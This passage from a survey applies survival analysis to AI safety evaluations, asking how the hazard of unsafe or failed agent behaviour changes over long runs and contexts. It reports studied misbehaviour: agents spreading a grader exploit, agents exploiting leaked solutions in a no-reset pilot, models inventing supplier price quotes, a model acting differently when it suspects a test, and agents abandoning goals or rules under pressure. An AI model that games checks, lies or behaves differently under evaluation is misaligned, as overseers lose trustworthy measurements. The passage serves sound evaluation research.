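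However, the mix of agents that fail also changes. Agents playing children cited impulse in 53.8% of their failures, compared with 18.7% for those playing seniors, and explanations also differ between models. If impulsive personas and models fail early, later explanations will cite impulse less often even if no agent's motives change. Bogdanov and colleagues treat the explanations as generated text, not as reliable evidence of what caused a decision.

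Social pressure in this experiment could also change from step to step. In half of the conditions, agents could see what their peers did, so what they saw depended on how many peers had already eaten. The regression includes only whether peers were visible. In that analysis, isolation had almost no effect in the pooled data (odds ratio 0.99) but was protective for Gemini (0.78). To measure the effect of social pressure over time, the analyst would have to enter at each step the number of peers who had already eaten and let its coefficient change.

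### The choice of model as a risk factor

The pooled regression also assumes that the odds ratio between any two models is the same at every step. If so, all the models' hazards would have the same shape on the log-odds scale and differ only in height. But the shapes vary, and include nearly flat curves, early spikes and double peaks.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the hazard was 12.5% at the first step and averaged about 0.75% over the rest, about a 17-fold drop. Its hazard ratio relative to any model with a flat hazard must therefore fall by the same factor. Part of this drop may come from selection between personas, with the highest-hazard personas dropping out first. Selection is a weaker explanation for the later peaks at steps 14–19, because a mixture of agents with constant hazards can only produce a falling hazard. Agents were told the time at every step and knew when the wait would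 end, so the late peaks may depend on the deadline and might not appear at step 14 of a longer run.

Current models also differ in when they fail. The main experiment by Tang and colleagues gives these average hazards per turn for the questions with false premises, leaving out failures on the opening question:

| Model | Turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.0% | 32.2% | 5.5% |
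| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.1% | 13.7% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.1% | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.5% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

Gemini's hazard is 2.3 times GPT-5.6 Terra's in turns 2–5 and 5.4 times in turns 6–10. If some questions are harder for both models, this ratio would normally fall over time, because Gemini fails on the hard questions sooner and is left with easier ones. The ratio after turn 10 is 1.9, but this means little because only seven of Gemini's 100 conversations were still going.

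On a second set of 100 questions, in which the user assumed a stereotype, Claude Sonnet 5 failed in nine conversations in the first five turns and GPT-5.6 Terra in none. After turn 5, GPT-5.6 Terra failed more often, in 20 of 100 conversations, compared with 12 of the remaining 91 for Sonnet 5. By turn 25 their totals were almost equal, at 20 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 21 for Sonnet 5. If the hazard ratio were constant, the chance that one model would account for all nine early failures would be about 0.1%. Allowing for the 12 possible comparisons between the four models on the two sets of questions raises that chance to just under 2%.

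A five-turn test on these questions would have made GPT-5.6 Terra look perfectly safe and given no usable hazard ratio. One weakness of the comparison is that Sonnet 5 also played the user and the judge, so it may have treated its own answers differently. The comparison between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Terra has no overlap between target and judge, and it also suggests that the hazard ratio changes.

### Other survival analyses

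Most other survival studies of AI runs estimate a single effect for each factor. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) estimated one hazard ratio per language for agents' compliance with misuse requests over up to ten attempts. Its model has a separate baseline for each task but assumes that a language's effect is the same on every attempt.

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) plots survival curves over ten turns for models that process both text and images, with and without additional safety training. The trained models stay safe for longer on every set of conversations. The curves would remain apart even if the training's effect had ended at turn 5, so the gap doesn't show that the training still protects at turn 10. Comparing the hazards on each turn would show whether the effect lasted.

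Many evaluations lack the published data needed for such an analysis. Bouke found complete or partial step-by-step records for only 26 of the 102 agent-safety evaluations in the audit. An analyst could estimate the hazard of an agent acting outside its permitted scope from just 11 of these, in some cases only after relabeling the records.

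## Experiments on long contexts, earlier behaviour and fading instructions

As an agent works, the number of steps, the amount of text in its context and its record of past actions grow together, so a study that only counts steps can't show which of these raises the risk of failure. Researchers can separate them by constructing the context, for example by adding 100,000 tokens of filler before an agent's first step, or by giving it a record of another model's bad decisions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, similarly distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the amount of text a model can read at once and the information a system keeps between steps. An agent can take hundreds of steps with a short context if its software keeps summarizing the history.

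Most of these experiments measure a failure rate after a prepared history, so they don't estimate the hazard at every step. They are still relevant because if a risk factor's effect depends on the length or content of the context, its hazard ratio will change as the context grows during a run.

### Padding an agent's context

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested four models on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools to carry out harmful tasks and harmless counterparts. They added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding to each task. They used the easiest version of the tasks, with step-by-step instructions, so that failures would reflect the padding and not the difficulty of the work. With random tokens placed after the task, the models reacted very differently:

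| Model | Score on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Falls from about 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens | Rise from about 5% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Collapses between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, reaches zero at 200,000 | Fall from about 80% to 40% or 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Falls by 10 points at 200,000 tokens | Dip slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jump |
| GPT-5 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tested | High throughout |

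Hadeliya and colleagues report Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10% in the abstract but as half the original rate in the results. The DeepSeek score at that length is also hard to interpret, because they list the model's limit as 128,000 tokens.

With no padding, GPT-4.1-nano complied with about 95% of harmful requests and Grok 4 Fast with about 20%, a ratio of almost 5. At 200,000 tokens, the rates were about 60% for GPT-4.1-nano and either 60% or 90% for Grok, so the ratio fell to 1.0 or 0.7. An evaluator who tested only short prompts would conclude that Grok was much more likely to refuse, which was no longer true at 200,000 tokens.

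However, a model can agree to a harmful task and then fail to complete it. At 200,000 tokens, Grok couldn't complete even harmless tasks, and GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful ones fell to a third of its original level. If failure means a completed harmful task, the long context made both models less dangerous. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals.

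Grok's collapse shows that a short test can miss the effect of context length. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens per step reaches 50,000 tokens at the end of a 50-step test, just before the decline starts. In a 500-step deployment, it would pass 100,000 tokens at step 100. Here the level of the risk factor changes over the run, and the test ends before the context is long enough to cause the decline.

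The content and position of the padding also affected performance. GPT-4.1-nano did best when the padding was passages from fiction, followed by encyclopedia articles related to the task, then random tokens, and did worst with descriptions of other tasks. The performance of both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok declined faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before. Padding after the task is probably the more realistic arrangement, because in a long run the agent's instructions usually come first and its own work accumulates after them.

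### Length without distraction

Filler can hurt a model's performance by distracting it or by hiding the information it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out both explanations. They inserted filler between the information and the question in short problems. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%.

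They then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it at all. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the information and the question. Llama's failure rate still rose on all four kinds of problem. The last two columns below give the average proportional increase for each additional 1,000 tokens:

| Problem | Failure rate, no filler | 7,500 tokens | 30,000 tokens | Increase per 1,000 tokens, up to 7,500 | Increase per 1,000 tokens, 7,500 to 30,000 |
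|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 3.0% | 38.0% | 53.0% | 40% | 1.5% |
| School mathematics | 13.9% | 17.2% | 33.5% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Multiple choice | 37.2% | 53.1% | 58.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Writing code | 42.7% | 64.7% | 92.7% | 5.7% | 1.6% |

An ordinary Cox model with context length as a factor assumes that every extra 1,000 tokens multiplies the hazard by the same amount. Here that is roughly true only for school mathematics, and even there most of the later rise came after 15,000 tokens. For the other problems, the first few thousand tokens increased failures far more than later ones did. Part of this levelling off is unavoidable because a failure rate can't exceed 100%, but that limit doesn't explain the multiple-choice results.

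Context length usually grows with the step number. If its effect flattens out in long contexts, a test of proportional hazards that assumes a linear effect will make the effect appear to fade over time. Analysts should therefore allow for a curved effect before concluding that the effect of context length changes during a run.

Each problem in this experiment is a single question, so the number of turns can't explain the drop in performance. The drop was smaller in larger models. With blank space as filler, GPT-4o still added variables perfectly at 30,000 tokens but lost 7 points on school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the same mathematics task. All of these models are old, and the size of the effect could be quite different in current ones.

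### Safeguards whose effect depends on length

Context length can also change how well a safeguard works. Du and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to recite the relevant information, then gave it only the recitation and the question in a fresh prompt. With no filler, this lowered the failure rate on school mathematics from 29.4% to 23.8%, a ratio of 0.81. With 26,250 tokens of distracting essays, it lowered the rate from 64.5% to 33.3%, a ratio of 0.52. The safeguard was more effective in the long context, by both ratio and difference, because the problem it addresses mattered more there.

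*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two monitors that judge whether a long interaction is unsafe. MAGE updates a memory after each step, while TRACE, the paper's own monitor, compresses the whole record at once and reads the compressed version alongside the original. On the shortest inputs of a benchmark called LongSafety, the safety rate was 78% for MAGE and 79% for TRACE. On the longest inputs, the rates were 55% and 76%, so the ratio of MAGE's failures to TRACE's rose from about 1.0 to 1.9. According to Hadeliya and colleagues, LongSafety uses inputs of about 5,000 tokens, so the difference appeared at lengths that an agent can reach within a few steps.

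In a growing context, each of these safeguards would have a hazard ratio that changes with the step number. But the ratio might be constant at any given context length, and an analyst can test this by including an interaction between the safeguard and context length. If the safeguard's effect changes because of context length rather than the number of steps, an operator can preserve the effect by controlling the length, however many steps the agent takes.

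### A record of unsafe actions

An agent's context also contains its past decisions, which may influence later ones. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models short scenarios in which an agent had already made three decisions and had to choose its next action from two safe and two unsafe options. When all three earlier decisions were harmful, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never chose an unsafe action in 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one in 76% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%.

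The four models that had always chosen safely switched to unsafe actions 91% to 98% of the time when the system prompt also asked them to stay consistent with their past conduct. The instruction did little harm by itself, since no model chose unsafe actions in more than 8% of scenarios when all three earlier decisions were safe. One harmful decision out of three raised Gemini's rate from 4% to 100%. Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% with one and 98% with two, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below with one and rose to 76% with two.

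This is an example of a constant factor with a changing effect. Even if the instruction is present and unchanged from the first step of a run, it has almost no effect while the agent's record is clean and a very large effect after one or two bad decisions. The instruction would look harmless in a short test where the agent happens to do nothing wrong. An analysis that ends each run at its first unsafe action would also miss the effect, for the same reason that it misses self-conditioning.

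The experiment doesn't show what happens after hundreds of steps, because the record consisted of three brief summaries. The unsafe decisions also appear to have come last in every mixed record, so the effect could depend on their recency as well as their number. Each result comes from one answer per scenario, mostly with reasoning turned off. Opus 4.7 chose unsafe actions 91% of the time in the main experiment but about 70% in the later one, apparently under the same conditions, so differences of 20 points between models may not be meaningful.

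The record can also include other agents' behavior. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems and shared a library of knowledge. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to "solve" the other 34. DeepMind reports that some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

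A test that stopped after 50 minutes would have recorded no use of this trick. But the experiment doesn't show that agents became more susceptible to bad examples, because more examples were also visible, more competitors were using the trick, and the unsolved problems were probably the hardest, which made honest progress slower. To measure susceptibility, researchers could show fresh groups the same single example at different times and compare how many agents copy it.

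### Persistent pressure over 51 replies

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, studied conversations in which a user keeps pursuing a harmful request. They tested three open models, and a second copy of each model played the user. The two requests were about specialized medical advice and weapons. A safety classifier labeled each of up to 51 replies per conversation.

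At the first reply, 85% to 100% of responses were safe, depending on the model and request. This fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the 51st. Averaged over the six combinations of model and request, the safe share fell by about 9 points per reply up to the sixth and by 0.4 points per reply after that. Extending the early decline in a straight line would wrongly predict no safe responses by the 12th reply. Assuming that the rate had settled by the sixth reply would also be wrong, because the safe share fell by another 16 to 23 points by the 51st.

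The published rates also allow a comparison between the two requests, early and late:

| Model | Unsafe at reply 6, medical and weapons | Ratio | Unsafe at reply 51, medical and weapons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54% and 45% | 1.2 | 72% and 62% | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57% and 39% | 1.5 | 78% and 56% | 1.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62% and 48% | 1.3 | 85% and 64% | 1.3 |

The effect of the request's topic barely changed between the 6th and 51st replies, even though unsafe replies became much more common. A test of six replies would have predicted the later ratio well, but a test of one reply would not have, because no model gave an unsafe first reply to the weapons request. The result again depends on the scale, since the odds ratios rose from 1.4 to 1.6 for GPT-OSS-20B, from 2.1 to 2.8 for Llama and from 1.8 to 3.2 for Gemma.

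These are not hazard ratios, because the rates include replies in conversations that had already gone wrong. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future evaluations report the time to the first unsafe reply.

The user's messages did not become more openly harmful over time. In the example that Salmani and Lewis plot, more than half of them counted as safe during much of the conversation after about the 20th reply, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the assistant was responding to the accumulated history and not just the latest message. But Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that an innocent-looking follow-up question can still pursue a harmful goal. They also point out that the number of turns, the user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies all grew together. A researcher could isolate the effect of the assistant's earlier replies by replacing the unsafe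 ones with refusals of the same length and then continuing the conversation.

### Goals after a long detour

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) made this kind of substitution in *Technical Report*, a study of *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal in its system prompt. Their agent managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal of reducing emissions but told the agent to pursue profit first, for up to 64 steps. The researchers then measured how well it returned to its emissions goal over the next ten steps. In some runs, simulated emails and news articles also urged it to keep pursuing profit.

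All four models drifted more after a longer detour. The strongest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never made the wrong kind of investment in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell old holdings. Only 40 of those runs, 20 in each of two settings, included the 64-step detour, so the 95% upper limit on its chance of a wrong investment at that length is about 7%, rather than the 1.2% calculated from all 240 runs.

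To test whether the length of the text caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell old holdings. In another version, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense. Drift then increased with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that the agents were copying their own past behavior. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

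Text length therefore seems to matter less for goals than it did for the problems that Du and colleagues set. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different models and a long context can make a model worse at solving problems without changing its goals.

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agents had a single goal and faced constant pressure to abandon it, all except the older GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. But several of them drifted when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already strayed from the goal. If it had strayed for 16 steps, both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking consistently returned to the correct goal, but after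 32 steps only GPT-5.1 did.

Part of this difference may come from how Menon and colleagues measure drift. Their score is the share of the fund in the wrong stocks, and many models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the wrong stocks they already held. Suppose the fund receives the same budget at every step, and the agent buys only the wrong stocks during the detour, then buys only the right ones and sells nothing. Ten steps after the detour ends, its drift score will be 16/26, or 62%, if the detour lasted 16 steps, and 32/42, or 76%, if it lasted 32. The agent behaves the same way after both detours, but it holds more of the wrong stocks at the end of the longer one.

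Another experiment by Menon and colleagues is better evidence that an instruction's effect depends on when the model receives it. They let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit, although both had followed a system-prompt goal faithfully when it was there from the start. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Sonnet 4.5 with thinking usually did too. An operator who tests a corrective instruction only at the beginning of a run may therefore overestimate how well it works later.

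These results depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency room where agents ranked patients, Menon and colleagues found that most models recovered fully from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. They suggest recovery was easier because the task was simpler, but the two settings also differed in length and in the values at stake.

### Rules under pressure in a codebase

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on more realistic work. The agents received 12 programming requests, one per step, along with a rule in the system prompt. In half of the experiments, comments in the code argued against the rule. One rule told the agent to favor speed over an extra security check, while the comments argued for security. According to an automated judge, GPT-5 mini broke this rule in none of its ten runs at the start and in all ten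 by step 9.

Because Saebo and colleagues randomized the order of the requests in each run, harder requests at the end can't explain the increase. But by step 9 the agent had also read many more comments than at step 1, so the pressure had risen along with the step number. If some runs had no comments until step 9, researchers could test whether the agent had become easier to persuade by comparing its response to the first comment in those runs with its response in runs where comments began at step 1.

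Violations sometimes rose over time even in the baseline runs, which had no comments. When the rule required agents to write passwords directly into the code, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it more often over time without any pressure. The automated judge did not classify these violations as deliberate, so the agents may have lost track of the rule. If violations rise both with and without pressure, the difference between the two rates can grow in percentage points while their ratio stays the same.

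The direction of drift also matters for safety. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly broke rules that conflicted with security or privacy, which made the code safer but the agents less obedient. Under pressure, Grok Code Fast 1 broke a rule that protected users' privacy. Saebo and colleagues conclude that checking at the start whether an agent follows its rules is not enough.

A rule can also disappear from the context, as in the compaction experiment mentioned earlier. This differs from a rule's effect fading while the rule is still there. An analyst can separate the two cases by recording at each step whether the rule is still in the context, and estimating its effect only from the steps where it is.

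### Instructions spread over several turns

Users often explain what they want bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared how models performed when they received a full instruction at once and when they received it in pieces over several turns. Splitting the instruction lowered the models' aptitude, which measures performance in their better runs, by 16% on average. Reliability fell more, with the best and worst runs for the same instruction differing by 50 points on average.

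This comparison points to a source of the within-task selection described earlier. Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early, make wrong assumptions and then rely on their earlier answers. Runs that start this way will tend to fail sooner than other runs of the same task. However, the comparison doesn't show how the hazard changes from turn to turn.

### Drift that levels off

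In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that conversations inevitably deteriorate. They measured how far three open models' word-by-word predictions diverged from GPT-4.1's, given the same conversation. In one experiment, the models played customers of an online shop or airline for about ten turns. In another, they rewrote a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while the user made increasingly conflicting requests. In both, the divergence fluctuated around a fairly stable level instead of growing steadily.

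Dongre and colleagues explain this with a restoring force that pulls the model back when it drifts too far. To estimate the force, they relate each change in divergence to its current level D:

change = a + bD + noise.

A negative b means high values tend to be followed by decreases, and the estimated long-run level is −a/b. Without reminders, the estimates of b were −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 and −1.43 for the two Llama models.

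However, a slope near −1 doesn't require a restoring force. Suppose the divergence on each turn is a fixed level m plus random noise independent of previous turns. The expected change from the current value D is then m − D, which gives a slope of exactly −1. If drift carried over from turn to turn and a force gradually corrected it, the slope would lie between −1 and 0. The estimates are also imprecise, since eight turns provide only seven changes. The results therefore support a stable level over these eight turns, but not a restoring force as the explanation.

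A long conversation can be unsafe even if the level of drift is stable. If that drift produces a constant hazard of 1% per turn, 63% of conversations will have failed by turn 100. The experiment also had no equivalent of the persistent users in Salmani and Lewis's study, where models were still getting worse after dozens of replies. Newer trading agents showed no drift over 30 steps, which is stronger evidence for stability because those agents were under constant pressure.

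Dongre and colleagues also tested reminders of the user's goal. In the customer conversations, reminders on turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%. In the rewriting task, the estimated long-run divergence fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one. Divergence usually dropped right after a reminder but sometimes rose again on later turns. Because the same conversations received both reminders, any difference between their effects could be due to the second coming later or to the model having already seen the first. Giving each conversation a single reminder at a randomly chosen turn, as in the random-step design described earlier, could separate these explanations.

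## Observations of long-running agents and deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far put a model into a situation researchers had prepared. An agent that works for a simulated year, or through 40 tasks in a row, builds up its own history, including its mistakes. Such runs are closer to real deployments, but it is harder to tell why failures become more or less common in them.

### A year of running a vending machine

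In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had nine language models run a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, ordered stock by email and set prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages. The model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could keep notes. For every model, sales stopped on average before the end of the run.

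In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, breakdowns usually began when an agent assumed that an order had arrived on the morning of its expected date, tried to stock the machine too early and misread the resulting error. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet then decided that the business had closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Since each delivery is a new chance to make this mistake, the number of deliveries may predict breakdowns better than the number of days.

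To test whether the agents broke down because their memory had filled up, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model's sales stopped with the average day its memory became full. The correlation across the nine models was only 0.17, and they concluded that growing input length could not be the sole explanation. But the correlation rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111.

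The higher figure doesn't show that a full memory causes breakdowns either. Both events are counted in simulated days, so an agent that does little each day will take more days to fill its memory and perhaps more days to make its first serious mistake.

Backlund and Petersson also point out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled. This could happen even if a full memory makes breakdowns more likely. If a full memory raised the hazard of a breakdown to a constant 2% per day, the average run would break down 50 days after the memory filled. A better test would compare the daily hazard before and after the memory fills, among runs that are still selling, but five runs per model are too few for that.

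These models are now old. *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' successor to its original benchmark, lasts a simulated year and 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. The company reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no signs of degradation. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders than in the first version, so the results may not be due entirely to stronger models.

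A steady rate of activity doesn't mean that the hazard of every failure is constant, and the final balance doesn't show when failures occurred. *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. The length of the test can also affect the ranking. In an Andon Labs chart shown at the AI Engineer (2026) conference, GPT-5.5 overtook Claude Fable 5 only late in the year.

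Lying to suppliers is closer to the failures that safety arguments address. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs describes Claude Opus 5.5 inventing price quotes on day 6 of one run and day 200 of another, and Grok 4.7 doing so on day 303. These examples show that models lie both early and late in a run, but not how often. The company counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was still in the model's context, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. If true prices drop out of the context more often late in a run, the recorded rate of lying could fall even if the model lies just as much.

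A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from the benchmark's paper and suspected that a supplier's closure was a setup. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th. When an agent suspects a test, its behavior over a simulated year may be a poor guide to its behavior over a year of real deployment.

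### Code that agents keep extending

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measured the quality of an agent's work as well as its success. Each of their 20 programming problems has three to eight checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and extends its earlier code. The benchmark clears the conversation between checkpoints and keeps only the files, so a longer conversation can't explain a decline from one checkpoint to the next.

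Two measures track the decline. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Erosion* is based on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function. Each function has a mass of

CC × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Across 11 models, verbosity rose in 90% of runs and erosion in 80%. The average number of functions above the threshold grew from 4.1 to 37 over a problem. In one of Claude Opus 4.6's programs, the main function grew from 84 lines to 1,099.

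Orlanski and colleagues then tested whether instructions could prevent this. An "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to avoid needless checks, deep nesting and overgrown functions, and a "plan-first" prompt told it to plan before coding. The agent received the prompt again at every checkpoint, so it could not get buried under later text. On GPT-5.4, the anti-slop prompt cut initial verbosity by 34.5%. After that, verbosity and erosion rose at about the same rate per checkpoint as without the prompt. The benchmark has since grown to 36 problems, and on this larger set GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt was an exception to this pattern.

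Parallel lines mean that the prompt's effect is constant as a difference, but not as a ratio. Suppose verbosity starts at 0.25 without the prompt and 0.164 with it, and rises by 0.0144 per checkpoint in both cases, which is the average slope for agents in the enlarged benchmark:

| Checkpoint | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 34% |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 25% |
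| 40 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 11% |

The last row extends the lines far beyond the data, and the finding of equal slopes rests on a non-significant result from only 20 problems. A developer who assumed instead that the prompt always removes a third of the verbosity would expect 0.53 at checkpoint 40.

Part of the decline may come from the specifications, since later checkpoints require more features. Orlanski and colleagues compare the agents with human projects, where verbosity rose by only 0.0022 per checkpoint. But the per-checkpoint rates aren't directly comparable, because a human checkpoint is one of up to 30 commits sampled from a project's whole history, while an agent's checkpoint is a new set of features. To isolate the effect of the agent's own earlier code, a researcher could replace it with a clean solution at, say, checkpoint 5 and compare the code the agent writes afterward with and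 without the replacement.

Worse code did not clearly lead to more failures. The correlation between erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.02, and prompts that roughly halved erosion did not consistently improve test results. The share of checkpoints where every test passed fell to 0.5% by the end. However, the tests include all those from earlier checkpoints, so one early error can count as a failure from then on, and the decline, like Mittal's averages, is not evidence of a rising hazard.

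### Agents that are never reset

A deployment made up of many short tasks repeats the conditions of a short test only if the agent starts each task afresh. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks both in separate new sessions and one after another in a single session, where the conversation and the agent's files carried over. These shared sessions had up to 20 personal-assistant tasks from GAIA2 or up to 40 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. Each task served as its own control, so harder tasks late in a session couldn't produce a false decline in performance.

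The effect of carrying history over from earlier tasks depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded about as often as in fresh sessions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate fell by 5.9 points on average. On GAIA2, Froger and colleagues found no clear relationship between a task's position in the session and the change in performance. This is some evidence that the effect stayed about the same from early tasks to late ones, although they don't report how large a trend the data could rule out.

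Results also became less consistent. Opus 4.6's average on the software tasks fell by only 0.8 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell from 44% to 40%. Each session builds up a different history, so the same task can be easy in one session and hard in another. The session's history then acts like an unobserved frailty that comparing runs of the same task no longer removes. Froger and colleagues highlight a larger drop for GPT-5.4, from 44.5% to 36.9%, but the 36.9% is inconsistent with their other figures. Over three attempts, a model that solves 60.2% of tasks at least once and 36.9% every time can average at most 52.4%, but they report an average of 53.6%.

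One identifiable source of harm in the history was scripts that agents wrote to fetch contacts or messages and then reused in later tasks. One script stopped after 130 contacts, even if there were more. Runs that used scripts with a fixed limit like this failed 22.8% of the time, compared with 13.3% for runs whose scripts checked that they had retrieved everything. The comparison is observational, and agents may have written worse scripts for harder tasks. But it illustrates how a shortcut that is harmless in one task can become a risk factor in later tasks that reuse it.

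Froger and colleagues enlarged the context window on the software tasks from 200,000 to a million tokens, so that the agents rarely had to summarize their history. All three models did worse with the larger window, and DeepSeek's loss grew from 6.1 points to 15.1.

Froger and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter model, Muse Glimmer-30B, to work without resets. Their method, Seq-RL, starts from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens and continues it for six tasks, rewarding the model on each task for its success there and on the tasks that follow. They compared it with ordinary training on single tasks and with versions that had only the saved session or only the six-task sequence. None of the training data involved software. Failure rates on the software tasks were:

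| Training | Failures in fresh sessions | Failures without resets | Ratio to untrained, fresh | Ratio to untrained, no resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.2% | 74.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Single tasks | 53.7% | 75.6% | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Six-task sequences only | 52.4% | 63.1% | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Saved session only | 52.4% | 58.7% | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Seq-RL (both) | 52.0% | 58.0% | 0.96 | 0.78 |

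Seq-RL had almost no benefit for software work in fresh sessions, so an evaluator who tested only those would miss its value. It helped only when the agent carried a history, and the benefit seemed to grow with that history. Without the training, the model solved fewer tasks as the session went on, ran almost no tests on its code by the end and increasingly submitted no changes at all. The model trained with Seq-RL showed none of these trends. Seq-RL is a clear case of a safeguard that is fixed before a run begins but whose effect changes during the run.

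Most of the gain came from practice with a long history, since training on the saved session alone did nearly as well. The amount of history may therefore matter more than the number of tasks completed. The result comes from one small model whose initial problem was much larger than that of the three frontier models, so it is uncertain whether they would benefit similarly.

In a discarded pilot run, a configuration error had left the correct solutions in the software's hidden history. Agents in continuous sessions discovered this during the early tasks and were solving 100% of tasks by the third. No agent in fresh sessions used the exploit, because each reset erased whatever the agent had found. A safety case based on separate tasks would have estimated the hazard of this kind of cheating at zero.

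### Safeguards in long ChatGPT conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) states that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. OpenAI gave no failure rates, but said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent and then, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

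The statement is important because it comes from a company that can see real conversations, but several patterns could explain it. Longer conversations offer more chances to fail, even if the hazard stays constant. People in crisis may also have longer conversations than other users. Or the hazard may rise with each reply because the model imitates its earlier answers or loses track of what the user said.

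To show that the effect of safety training fades, OpenAI would have to compare models with and without the training at the same points in similar conversations. Even a rising hazard wouldn't be enough to show this.

About a week after the first statement, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reported that a model update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. OpenAI later wrote that it had improved ChatGPT's recognition of warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation. For GPT-5.5 Instant, it reported that safe responses had improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm.

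These are large gains, but each percentage is an average. A 70% reduction could mean 70% fewer failures at every point in a conversation, or 90% fewer in the first ten replies and hardly any change after the hundredth. OpenAI could show which occurred by publishing the hazard at each reply number before and after the update.

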